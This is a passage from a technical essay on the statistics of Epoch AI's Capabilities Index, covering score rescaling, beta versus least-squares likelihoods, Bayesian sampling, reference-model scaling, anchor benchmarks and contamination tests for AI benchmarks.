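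Some benchmark runs are also incomplete. OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini. The missing 23 problems could change a score by less than five points, which is tolerable if the table records the number of problems attempted.

### Converting results to a common form

The ECI equation predicts a fraction between 0 and 1, where 0 means no ability at all on the benchmark. Multiple-choice tests don't work like that. A model that guesses at random on GPQA Diamond, which offers four answers to each question, will get about 25%. Epoch therefore rescales such scores:

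rescaled score = (score − score from guessing) / (1 − score from guessing)

Rescaling GPQA Diamond scores to correct for guessing turns 25% into 0 and leaves 100% unchanged. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 55% and 65%, become 40% and 53%, so the gap between Epoch's and Anthropic's figures grows from 10 points to 13. The Policy Lab does not rescale the scores. It includes the guessing rate in its equation, so its curve levels off at 25% instead of 0. The two methods predict the same average score but treat the scatter around it differently.

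A few models do worse than guessing. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's evaluation because the grader gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format. The rescaled score would be −13%, which the equation can't produce. It also reflects the model's ability to follow instructions more than its ability in science.

Perfect scores cause a similar problem, because the S-shaped curve approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a simple fix, which raises scores below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowers scores above 0.999 to 0.999. An expected score of 99.9% requires slope × (capability − difficulty) to equal 6.9, and 99.99% requires 9.2. That gap is as large as the one between 50% and 91%, yet a perfect score on a short test gives no reason to prefer one limit to the other. The ECI is sensitive to the choice of upper limit, as Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's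 newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Zhu, who had 89 scores at exactly 0 or 1, used the same 0.001 adjustment in a different statistical model. Halving the adjustment changed the estimated fall in prices only from 0.50 to 0.49 a year on a log scale.

Some benchmarks don't report scores as fractions. In WebDev Arena, people compare two models' work, and the results are converted to Elo ratings, which have no maximum. Epoch leaves such benchmarks out. Zhu divided percentages by 100 on four benchmarks and dropped two others whose scale was unclear, which removed 67 scores. If a score of 45% were entered as 45 instead of 0.45, clipping would turn a middling result into a perfect one.

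The last problem is that some models have several scores on the same benchmark. Epoch keeps only the highest, while Zhu keeps them all and counts each as a separate observation. The 4,605 scores cover 3,796 distinct pairs of a model and a benchmark, and the 809 extra scores come from 357 of those pairs. TriviaQA, an old general-knowledge test, has 115 scores for 39 models.

Keeping every score avoids the bias towards lucky results, but it treats the third report of a TriviaQA score as if it were as informative as the first. If one developer copied the number from another's paper, it is a clone like those Guinnane found in the population data. It would be better to keep all the scores but give those for the same model and benchmark a shared error, as statisticians do with related historical sources.

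### The four-score rule

A model enters the ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling. On GPQA Diamond, that means raw scores between 32.5% and 92.5%. Scores nearer the ends don't count toward the four, because the curve is almost flat there. Once a model qualifies, Epoch keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones. An earlier version of the rule accepted any four scores.

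Under the newer rule, the March 2023 GPT-4's scores of 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME don't count, so it needs four scores from other benchmarks. The rule is most likely to exclude new releases that few people have tested and models tested only on benchmarks far too easy or far too hard for them. Small models are also more likely to be excluded because Epoch AI prioritizes testing frontier models. A separate rule keeps all models from before 2023 out of the index, including GPT-3 and its predecessors, because there is too little data on them.

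Epoch AI has a looser requirement for its indices of ability in a single field, such as maths. A model needs scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field, so these estimates are based on less data.

Fariss and colleagues needed no such minimum, because when a country had no figures for a year, they could estimate that year from its other years. Epoch assumes nothing about how a model's capability relates to its release date or developer, so it has to estimate each model's capability from that model's own scores.

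A minimum number of scores per model isn't strictly necessary. Zhu kept models with very few scores and reported the uncertainty of each estimate. The standard errors range from 0.033 to 3.337, so readers who check them can tell which estimates are nearly worthless. Epoch's minimum suits a public ranking, where many people will look at the estimate and ignore its uncertainty interval. In a statistical study, it discards data, including evidence about the benchmarks used to test the excluded models.

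### Mostly empty cells

About 6% of the cells in the Policy Lab's table contain a score, an average of about six scores per model. Zhu's table is 7.6% full, with scores on an average of five benchmarks per model. The table for an earlier version of the ECI, with 1,123 results for 147 models on 39 benchmarks, was about 20% full because Epoch AI had chosen models and benchmarks with better coverage. The percentage therefore depends on how many obscure models and benchmarks the table includes, and the number of scores per model is a better guide to how well anyone can estimate a model's capability.

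The scores are also concentrated in a few benchmarks, with ten of the 64 in Zhu's table accounting for 43% of the filled cells. GPQA Diamond has the widest coverage, but its 255 models are only a third of the total. The tests closest to paid work have some of the worst coverage. GDPval, which uses tasks from real occupations, has scores for 11 models, and the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, has scores for 12. An index built from this table therefore mostly reflects performance on questions, puzzles and short programming tasks.

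Coverage is best for the strongest models, because developers and leaderboards test them on more benchmarks. In Zhu's estimates, the typical standard error is 0.084 for the most capable fifth of models and 0.187 for the least capable fifth. Zhu had expected larger errors for the top models, because saturated benchmarks would blur the differences between them, but in this table the extra scores outweighed the saturation.

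If a model has no reported score on a benchmark, its cell in the table should stay empty. Entering a zero would record that the model failed the test, and entering the benchmark's average would add a result that nobody measured, much like the interpolated figures that Fariss and colleagues removed from their historical sources. But leaving cells empty is enough only if the missing scores are missing for reasons unrelated to their values, and developers have obvious reasons to leave out bad results.

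The gaps also depend on release dates. In Epoch's data for the three maths benchmarks in the example, no model has scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. Only five have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME: the two GPT-4s, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1-8B. With these three benchmarks alone, any comparison between a model that has only a GSM8K score and one that has only a FrontierMath score would depend on those five models, four of which scored 4% or less on OTIS Mock AIME.

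## Writing the statistical model and fitting it

The ECI's S-shaped equation gives an expected score for each model on each benchmark. Actual scores differ from the expected ones, sometimes by a lot, and fitting the equation requires an assumption about how large these differences tend to be. That assumption determines how much weight each score gets, and therefore how wide the intervals are.

### The least-squares fit

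In 2025, Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had to estimate 255 numbers, a capability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It calculates the expected scores, squares the difference between each expected score and the actual one, and adds up the squares. It then adjusts all the unknowns in whatever direction lowers the total, and repeats these steps until no small adjustment lowers the total further. The fit usually takes a few seconds at most.

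The total also includes a penalty on large parameter values, known as L2 regularization, which pulls poorly measured values towards zero. The penalty acts as a prior. If the errors are normally distributed and the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, minimising the squared errors plus the squared parameter values gives the most probable parameter values.

The fitted equation reproduced the scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² (the share of the variation in scores that the equation explains) was 0.81. Ho and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on these, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve and provide little information about where it starts to rise.

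Each error bar shows how far one model's capability can move from its best-fitting value before the total misfit rises by 5%. Longer bars indicate weaker evidence, but the 5% is not a probability. If all scores are about equally noisy, moving a capability by one standard error raises the total misfit by only about 0.1%. The rise grows with the square of the distance, so a 5% rise takes a move of about seven standard errors. The bars also depend on the size of the table. Doubling it with scores from unrelated models would lengthen every bar by about 40%, even though the evidence about the original models would be unchanged.

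### Shifting and stretching the scale

Scores alone can't determine the numbers on a capability scale. The table shows this for a model at 150 taking WeirdML.

| | Capability | Difficulty | Slope | Slope × (capability − difficulty) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI values | 150 | 145.4 | 0.08 | 0.368 | 59% |
| Add 100 to capability and difficulty | 250 | 245.4 | 0.08 | 0.368 | 59% |
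| Double capability and difficulty, halve the slope | 300 | 290.8 | 0.04 | 0.368 | 59% |

Adding the same constant to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged, so the scores can't favour one set of values over another. Fixing one benchmark's difficulty at 0 prevents this shift. However, doubling all the capabilities and the other difficulties while halving the slopes would still leave the predictions unchanged, so fitting the model requires a second constraint.

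Ho and colleagues used WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, for both constraints, setting its slope to 1 and its difficulty to 0. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5, at high effort, is at 2.65. The two models are 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit on the WinoGrande scale equals about 23.8 ECI points. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 is at 1.60, which converts to 125.0 on the ECI, close to the 125.7 it had in an earlier fit of the index.

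Multiplying everything by −1 also leaves the predictions unchanged but puts the best models at the bottom of the scale. Setting one slope to a positive number prevents this.

Fariss and colleagues set every slope to 1 in their historical estimates, so they didn't have to fix the stretch separately. A 10% rise in GDP means the same thing in every source, but capability has no such natural unit.

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this depends on the choice of curve. Replacing every capability and difficulty with its exponential, and the S-curve with a matching one, would give exactly the same predictions. Equal ratios would then mean what equal differences mean now. The data support the order of the models and their expected scores, but the equal spacing is partly a convention.

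### The beta likelihood

On 4 November 2026, Epoch replaced its earlier method with a Bayesian one. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) presents the change as a way to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. The equation for the expected score is unchanged, but the likelihood, which describes how observed scores scatter around the expected score, is new.

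Least squares penalizes a five-percentage-point miss equally everywhere on the scale, as if the errors in every score followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation. That assumption makes little sense near the top. If a model's expected score is 97% and the standard deviation is 10 points, a bell curve would put 38% of its results above 100%.

Epoch AI uses the beta distribution instead, a family of curves that covers only the range from 0 to 1:

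score ~ Beta(μ × k, (1 − μ) × k), with k = (1 − 4σ²) / (4σ²)

standard deviation of the score = 2σ × √(μ × (1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score from the S-shaped equation, and σ is the benchmark's noise level, meaning the standard deviation of scores for a model whose expected score is 50%. If σ is 0.10, then k is 24. For a model expected to score 50%, the distribution is Beta(12, 12), which is symmetric around 50% and has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. For a model expected to score 97%, it is Beta(23.28, 0.72), which is concentrated near 100% and has a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points.

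Luck on a test of separate questions produces noise of the same form. If a model has the same chance μ of answering each of *n* questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score is √(μ × (1 − μ) / *n*), which matches Epoch's formula when *n* is 1 / (4σ²). A noise level of 0.10 is therefore what luck would produce on a 25-question test. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so luck alone would give it a noise level of about 0.036. Any noise above that must come from differences in prompts and scaffolds, and from models being unusually good or bad at the subject for their overall capability.

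Epoch's model gives each benchmark its own noise level, so erratic benchmarks carry less weight than consistent ones. Fariss and colleagues instead used a single error spread for all their GDP series, which probably made the intervals around ordinary figures too wide. Epoch's model does not adjust the noise level for who ran the test, so a score from a developer's press release gets the same noise level as one from a careful outside evaluation on the same benchmark.

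Another problem with the beta distribution is that it can't produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch enters perfect scores as 99.9%. The fit then treats 99.9% as a precise result. With a noise level of 0.10, the expected score that best explains it is 98.8%. A higher expected score would fit worse, because it would concentrate the distribution even closer to 100%. If Epoch entered perfect scores as 99.99% instead, the best-fitting expected score would be 99.3%. Taken alone, that change would raise the model's implied capability by 2.3 points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and by 6 points on one as shallow as WeirdML. In the full fit, other scores would limit this increase. This effect is a likely reason for the sensitivity to clipping that Tim H found.

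### The priors

Epoch fits the model on a raw scale, then converts the results to ECI points. The priors below apply to the raw scale. A quantity with a log-normal distribution is always positive, and its logarithm follows a bell curve.

| Unknown | Prior | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of each model | Flat from −50 to 50 | None |
| Difficulty of each benchmark | Flat from −50 to 50 | All difficulties add up to 0 |
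| Slope of each benchmark | Log-normal with median 1 | All slopes multiply to 1 |
| Noise level of each benchmark | Log-normal around a shared median | Between 0 and 0.5 |
| Shared median of the noise levels | Log-normal with median 0.1 | None |
| Spread of the slopes, on a log scale | Log-normal with median 0.5 | None |
| Spread of the noise levels, on a log scale | Log-normal with median 0.5 | None |

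(The last three have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale.)

Constraining the difficulties prevents the scale from shifting, and constraining the slopes prevents it from stretching. These two constraints replace Ho and colleagues' reliance on WinoGrande, so one badly measured benchmark no longer sets the raw scale. Requiring positive slopes also rules out a solution in which the capability scale is reversed.

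The flat priors for capability are so wide that, in practice, a model's scores determine its estimate. If a typical slope is about 0.13, between the slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, one raw unit equals nearly eight ECI points and the prior covers more than 700 points.

The priors for slopes and noise levels are hierarchical, so the fit estimates typical values across all benchmarks and uses them to stabilize the estimates for benchmarks with few scores. The prior puts a 90% probability on the median noise level being between about 4 and 23 percentage points, and the scores then narrow this range. A benchmark with 200 scores gets a noise level based almost entirely on its own results, while one with five scores stays close to the typical value unless those scores are very unusual.

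### Drawing values from the posterior

With 59 benchmarks and 264 models, the fit has more than 440 unknowns. Even ten possible values for each would make too many combinations to check one by one, so Epoch uses a sampler, a program that moves through the combinations and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

Epoch uses the No-U-Turn Sampler in the software package PyMC. The sampler simulates a ball rolling over a landscape whose valleys are the probable combinations of parameter values. It gives the ball a random push, follows it until it starts to double back, and picks a point along the path as the next draw. It then pushes the ball again from that point.

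Estimates of benchmark difficulty and model capability rise and fall together, because if a group of hard benchmarks is harder than it looked, the models that took them must be more capable too. These correlations make sampling slow. With PyMC's default settings, Epoch AI needed about 12,000 draws in each run of the sampler, called a chain. It now starts with a short pilot run to measure the correlations, then uses them to transform the parameters so that they are less correlated and vary on more similar scales. After that, 1,000 draws in each of four chains are usually enough. Epoch says the transformation saves time without changing the results.

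Epoch accepts the draws only if they pass three checks. There can be no divergences, which are points where the simulated path breaks away from the one it should follow. Every unknown needs an effective sample size of at least 400. Neighbouring draws resemble each other, so 4,000 of them may hold only as much information as a few hundred independent ones. R-hat, a statistic that compares the chains, must be at most 1.01 for every unknown. A value near 1 means the chains have converged on the same answer. If a fit fails, Epoch reruns it with up to 16,000 draws per chain and, as a last resort, returns to the default settings with up to 32,000.

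Comparing chains matters because a single chain can seem to have converged while stuck at the wrong solution. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent project that extended the PyMC approach to four separate capabilities, had this problem. Four of its ten runs settled on a second solution, which moved its estimates of when AI would reach various human levels by a few months to years. The ordinary ECI has only one capability per model, so it should be less prone to this. Even so, passing every check only shows that the fit describes its own posterior accurately. A separate test is needed to find out whether the intervals contain the true values often enough.

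### What the new method changed

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, report that the published values changed by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, and that no frontier model's value changed notably. The newsletter also gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 169, up from 166 in September, but Epoch had gathered new scores in the meantime, so the method may not explain the increase. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, set a record of 174.

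Epoch mainly changed how it produces the intervals and what they mean. The earlier ones were bootstrap intervals, as Zhu notes. A bootstrap refits the equation to many random resamples of the data and measures how much the answers vary. In the fit from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6 with a 90% interval of 133.0 to 138.0, and o3 at 147.1 with an interval of 145.3 to 148.5. When a model has only a handful of scores, the resamples reuse the same few numbers, which are a poor guide to what another benchmark would have shown. The Bayesian interval uses the fit's estimate of each benchmark's noise, so even a model with four scores gets a sensible range, provided the likelihood is about right.

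The new method also makes it easy to compare two models. Each of the 4,000 draws contains a value for every model, so Epoch can count how often one model's value is higher than another's. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Nobody could calculate these probabilities reliably from the models' separate intervals, because some errors affect both models. For example, if a benchmark is harder than estimated, every model tested on it is somewhat more capable than its estimate.

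### Why the reference models have no interval

On the raw scale, every model has an interval, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The two lose theirs when Epoch converts the draws to ECI points. For each draw, the conversion is:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (model − Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (GPT-5 − Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

All the values on the right are raw capabilities from that draw. The formula gives 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5 in every draw, so uncertainty about their raw capabilities appears in the other models' rescaled values, as these three made-up draws show.

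| Draw | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (raw) | GPT-5 (raw) | Another model (raw) | Other model's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 154.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 154.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 156.1 |

The third model has the same raw capability in every draw, yet its ECI varies by two points. If Epoch had fixed a different pair of models at 130 and 150, GPT-5 would have an interval and those two would not.

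The effect grows with distance from the pair. If the fit overstates the raw gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by about 5%, correcting it would raise a model at 140 by half a point and a model at 174 by 2.3 points. Errors in the estimates for these two models, from 2024 and 2025, therefore most affect the scores of the ECI's newest and most interesting models.

Fariss and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting predictions in each source's own units, and the same approach would work here. For example, a predicted interval for a model's FrontierMath score doesn't depend on any reference model, although it is less convenient than a single index.

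### Zhu's simpler equation

Zhu starts from the same S-shaped relationship but transforms the scores before fitting. The logit of a score is the natural logarithm of its odds, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.41 and 97% becomes 3.48. On this scale the curve turns into a straight line:

logit of score = slope × (capability − difficulty) + error

The errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.449, the same for all 64 benchmarks. Zhu fixes the scale by giving GPQA Diamond a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, then uses a set of anchor benchmarks to connect older models with newer ones.

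This is the closest AI counterpart to the historical model by Fariss and colleagues. They also transformed their figures and assumed normally distributed errors, with one shared spread for each group of sources. They used the logarithm because GDP has no upper limit, whereas the logit suits a percentage, which is bounded at both ends.

Zhu used a single spread because a beta likelihood had no maximum on this table of scores, and separate spreads collapsed to zero on benchmarks with few results. Both problems can arise, for example, when only two models have taken a benchmark, because a curve with an adjustable difficulty and slope can pass exactly through both scores. The fit then improves without limit as the noise shrinks, and the program estimates that the benchmark has no noise. One shared spread prevents this because hundreds of other scores keep it above zero. Epoch can use separate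 noise levels because its log-normal prior makes values very close to zero extremely improbable.

Zhu's choice gives an erratic benchmark as much weight as a consistent one with the same slope. It also has a large effect near 0% and 100%. The table compares the typical miss, in percentage points, under the three methods, each set to match a logit error of 0.45 at an expected score of 50%.

| Expected score | Ho and colleagues (least squares) | Epoch AI (beta) | Zhu (logit) |
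|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| 80% | 11.3 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| 95% | 11.3 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 11.3 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

Zhu's assumption is implausibly strict for scores near 100%. On a test with 198 questions, one wrong answer changes the score by half a point, which is already more than the typical miss of 0.4 points in the last row. Zhu enters a perfect score as 99.9%, or 6.9 in logits. Under Zhu's assumption, that is more than seven standard deviations above an expected score of 97%, although a model with that expected score could get a perfect score on a short test without it being remarkable.

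### A worked example with two benchmarks

Zhu's straight-line equation can be solved by hand if the difficulties and slopes are known. Suppose a new model scores 60% on WeirdML and 55% on ARC-AGI, and each score has a logit error of 0.45, close to Zhu's figure. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4, and the slopes are 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI.

First, find the capability that each score implies, by dividing the logit by the slope and adding the difficulty:

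WeirdML: 145.4 + 0.405 / 0.08 = 150.5

ARC-AGI: 145.4 + 0.201 / 0.21 = 146.4

The uncertainty of each estimate is the logit error divided by the slope, which is 5.6 points for WeirdML and 2.1 for ARC-AGI. The estimates differ by 4.1 points, well within what errors of this size would produce, so the scores don't conflict.

The best combination weights each estimate by its slope squared divided by the error variance (0.45², or 0.2025):

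WeirdML: 0.08² / 0.2025 = 0.032

ARC-AGI: 0.21² / 0.2025 = 0.218

ARC-AGI gets 87% of the weight because its slope is steeper. The weighted average is 146.9, compared with an unweighted average of 148.4. Its standard error is one divided by the square root of the total weight, or 2.0 points. With a flat prior, the posterior is a normal distribution centred on the weighted average with a standard deviation equal to that standard error. The 90% interval therefore extends 1.645 standard errors on either side, from about 143.6 to 150.2.

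Now suppose the model also scores 97% on an easy, nearly saturated benchmark with a difficulty of 125 and a slope of 0.15. That score implies a capability of 148.2. How much it informs the capability estimate depends on the noise assumption.

| Noise assumption for the third score | Its logit error | Its share of the weight | Combined estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No third score | – | – | 146.9 | 143.6 to 150.2 |
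| Same number of percentage points everywhere (least squares) | 3.87 | 0.6% | 146.9 | 143.6 to 150.2 |
| Shrinks as in Epoch's beta likelihood | 1.32 | 5% | 146.9 | 143.7 to 150.2 |
| Same number of logits everywhere (Zhu) | 0.45 | 31% | 147.3 | 144.5 to 150.0 |

(The first two errors are approximations based on the observed score.)

The saturated benchmark supplies almost none of the evidence under the first two assumptions, as it should, but nearly a third under Zhu's. If the model had scored 99% instead of 97%, the combined estimate would be 149.6 with Zhu's noise and 147.0 with Epoch's. Correcting a few errors in the answer key could raise a score on an easy test by two percentage points, so Epoch's likelihood is the safer choice for frontier models, which have many scores in this range.

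*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a toy model to show how precision falls as a benchmark saturates. In the model, a score of 50% on the private version of FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The post assumes that the noise is the same number of percentage points at every score. If the noise instead shrinks as scores approach 100%, as Epoch assumes, the second margin would be about 1.7. Uncertainty would then still more than double between the two scores, rather than grow about fivefold.

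The worked example treats the difficulties and slopes as known, which leaves out one source of error. If each difficulty had its own standard error of two points, the two-benchmark interval would be roughly 142.8 to 151.5, about 30% wider than before. Epoch's full fit accounts for this error because every draw contains a different set of difficulties and slopes. Their uncertainty depends on which models were run on which benchmarks, and it is greatest where groups of benchmarks have few models in common.

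## Linking old benchmarks to new ones

Old and new models have mostly been tested on different benchmarks, so any comparison between them depends on the few they share, called anchor benchmarks. Psychometricians use the term "equating" for placing results from different tests on a common scale.

### What a shared benchmark supplies

Suppose older models had taken only old benchmarks and newer models had taken only new ones. The fit could still rank the models within each group. But adding 50 to every capability and difficulty in the newer group alone would leave every expected score unchanged, so the scores would fit equally well with the newer models far ahead or far behind. In the least-squares fit by Ho and colleagues, the penalty on large values would pull both groups towards zero, making models from 2023 and 2026 look much closer than they are.

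One shared benchmark solves the problem. In this made-up example, an evaluator has fitted the two groups separately, each on its own arbitrary scale.

| | Scale for older models | Scale for newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Shared benchmark's difficulty | 20 | 50 |
| Shared benchmark's slope | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| An older model's capability | 12 | – |
| A newer model's capability | – | 58 |

The benchmark is the same test in both groups, so its two slopes must describe the same curve. One point on the newer scale therefore equals 0.20 / 0.10 = 2 points on the older one. The newer model is 8 points above the benchmark's difficulty on the newer scale, or 16 points on the older scale. The benchmark's difficulty on the older scale is 20, so the newer model is at 20 + 16 = 36, which is 24 points above the older model. As a check, both scales give the newer model an expected score of 83% on the shared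 benchmark.

A shared model gives less information for linking two scales than a shared benchmark does, because a model has a capability but no slope. One shared model is enough to determine how far to shift a scale, but determining how much to stretch it requires a second shared model with a different capability.

Linking benchmarks also requires informative scores from both groups of models, and scores near zero provide very little information. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 GPT-4 scores higher than Llama 3.1-8B on GSM8K (92% to 82%) but lower on OTIS Mock AIME (1% to 3%), probably because one or two lucky answers decide the order when scores are this low. The index, which uses all their scores, puts GPT-4 ten points ahead.

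### How error builds up

Often the two models being compared have no benchmark in common. A 2023 model may share one benchmark with a 2024 model, which shares a different one with a 2026 model. Each link in such a chain adds error to both the shift and the stretch. For illustration, the table uses an assumed typical error of 1.5 points in the shift and 10% in the stretch for one link.

| Links in the chain | Shift, independent errors | Shift, all in one direction | Stretch, independent errors | Stretch, all in one direction |
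|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.1 points | 3.0 points | 14% | 21% |
| 4 | 3.0 points | 6.0 points | 20% | 46% |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the total error grows with the square root of the number of links. A real table of scores also offers many routes between two models, and averaging four equally good, independent routes would halve this error. Errors in the same direction don't cancel along a chain or across routes, and they are quite likely here because each generation of models may have trained on the popular tests of the generation before.

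### Fitting everything together or fixing the anchors first

Epoch AI fits all its models and benchmarks together, so every model tested on more than one benchmark helps link them, and uncertainty about the links widens the credible intervals. The drawback is that a new score can slightly shift estimates even for models whose own data haven't changed, as Epoch AI warns. The newest benchmarks are likely to cause such shifts, because Ho and colleagues suspected that their fit overestimated the difficulty of recent tests with few good scores. If later results lower a benchmark's estimated difficulty, the capability estimates of models that took it will also fall a little.

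Epoch AI plans to keep the two reference models' scores fixed as it adds benchmarks, but every other model's score can still change.

Zhu's method has two stages. The first fits only the ten anchor benchmarks, using the 480 models with scores on them. The second holds the anchors' difficulties and slopes fixed and estimates everything else. This prevents a recent benchmark with five scores from distorting the scale that connects 2023 to 2026, and readers can see which benchmarks link those years and test them. The drawbacks are that a defect in an anchor affects all the other estimates, and that the second stage treats the anchors' difficulties as exactly known.

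Epoch does something similar for its single-subject indices. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these indices keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate only the models' capabilities. It adds that the results can't show long-term trends by subject. This is probably because the general fit already accounts for those trends. If models had improved faster at maths than at everything else, a fit with one capability per model would give the maths benchmarks steeper slopes, and a maths index built on those slopes would rise at about the same pace as the general one.

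Running both kinds of fit on the same table would be an easy way to check how well each model is linked to the rest of the scale. If a model's position differs much between the two fits, its link is weak.

### When the benchmark itself changes

A corrected benchmark has to be linked to its earlier version. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The second version followed on 12 June, after human checks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the review corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Mantell and Stewart report that the ranking of models stayed similar but all scores rose. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the main part and 88% on the hardest tier.

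Correcting a benchmark can raise scores enough to look like a new generation of models. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, excluding flawed ones and fixing the grading. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%, and Fable 5's from 47% to 76%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.13, increases like these correspond to about ten ECI points. If a table listed original scores for older models and corrected scores for newer ones in the same column, the effect of the correction would appear in the fit as progress in AI.

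Epoch AI avoids this by treating the two versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope. But it drops the old score of any model tested on both, so the versions have no models in common and are linked only through other benchmarks. Counting both scores in full would use nearly the same evidence twice. Keeping both scores and including a shared error term for them would avoid that and preserve the most direct link between the versions.

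After smaller repairs, a benchmark's old and new scores can stay in a single column. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded faults in two problems. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch re-graded its saved answers. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on that tier.

The way reviewers look for errors also affects the corrected scores. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred AI system, describes reviewing every question that at least one strong model got wrong. This uses reviewers' time sensibly but misses questions where every strong model's answer matches a wrong answer key, so the corrections will mostly raise scores. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), which describes a new set of maths problems, reports four answers corrected during the evaluation rounds, three of them to the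 answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. The corrections are presumably right, but finding errors this way raises the scores of the models whose answers expose them and leaves in the test any errors that no model exposes.

Many older benchmarks never get a second version. Gema and colleagues, whom *Jais 3* cites, estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, contain errors. Among models that score above about 93%, differences on MMLU may reflect the faulty questions as much as the sound ones. MMLU is also one of the ten benchmarks that link the others on Zhu's scale.

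### Ten anchors and two tests

Zhu fixed the rule for choosing anchor benchmarks before estimating anything. A benchmark qualified if it had at least ten scores from models released before 1 July 2024 and at least ten from models released after it, and if the later models' scores had a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points. The standard deviation requirement is meant to exclude benchmarks that no longer distinguish between recent models.

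The second condition is weaker than it sounds because it counts small models as well as the best ones. Zhu also measured saturation at the frontier, calling a benchmark saturated once half of the most capable tenth of models scored within five points of perfect. Only three of the 64 benchmarks met that definition, all of them anchors: HellaSwag (common sense) in 2023, MATH Level 5 (competition problems) in 2025, and OTIS Mock AIME in 2026. These three can link weaker models across the two periods but provide little information about the strongest.

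Contamination, which happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, is a particular worry for anchors. A contaminated model scores above its capability on that test. If this happens mainly to newer models, the benchmark shows differential functioning, meaning that it is easier or harder for one group of models than for another of equal capability. Using such a benchmark as an anchor misplaces the whole newer group, even relative to benchmarks that never leaked.

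Two models with almost the same estimated capability can score very differently on GSM8K. In the earlier ECI fit that Epoch AI published with its data, Falcon-180B, from September 2023, has a capability of 114.0, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, from September 2024, has 113.6. Falcon scored 54% on GSM8K and Qwen scored 84%. Qwen's training data may have included the questions, or questions much like them. Qwen is also a specialist coding model, and its training may instead have made it better at short calculations than at the other tests in the index.

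To test an anchor, Zhu added a term to the equation:

logit of score = slope × (capability − difficulty − shift) + error

The *shift* applies only to models in the newer group. If the benchmark works the same way for all models, the shift should be about zero, and a likelihood-ratio test checks whether including it improves the fit by more than chance would. Saturation can cause a false alarm because scores bunch up near 100%, and newer models are more often in that range. Zhu therefore added a nonlinear capability term to the equation before adding the shift, and counted only the flags that remained.

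Zhu preregistered two versions of the test. The main version compares models released before the benchmark was published with models released after. This comparison is best suited to detecting contamination, because nobody can train on an unpublished benchmark. The secondary version groups models by calendar year of release.

| Anchor | Main source of scores | Before and after publication | By calendar year |
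|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Developers | Too few earlier models | Flagged |
| WinoGrande | Developers | Too few earlier models | Flagged |
| ARC (school science, from the institute AI2) | Developers | Too few earlier models | Flagged |
| HellaSwag | Developers | Too few earlier models | Flagged |
| GSM8K | Developers | Too few earlier models | Flagged |
| GPQA Diamond | Epoch AI | Too few earlier models | Flagged |
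| MATH Level 5 | Epoch AI | Too few earlier models | Not flagged |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Epoch AI | Flagged | Not flagged |
| WeirdML | Outside leaderboard | Flagged | Not flagged |
| METR Time Horizons | Outside leaderboard | Flagged | Too few later models |

(METR Time Horizons measures how long a task, in skilled human working time, a model can complete half the time.)

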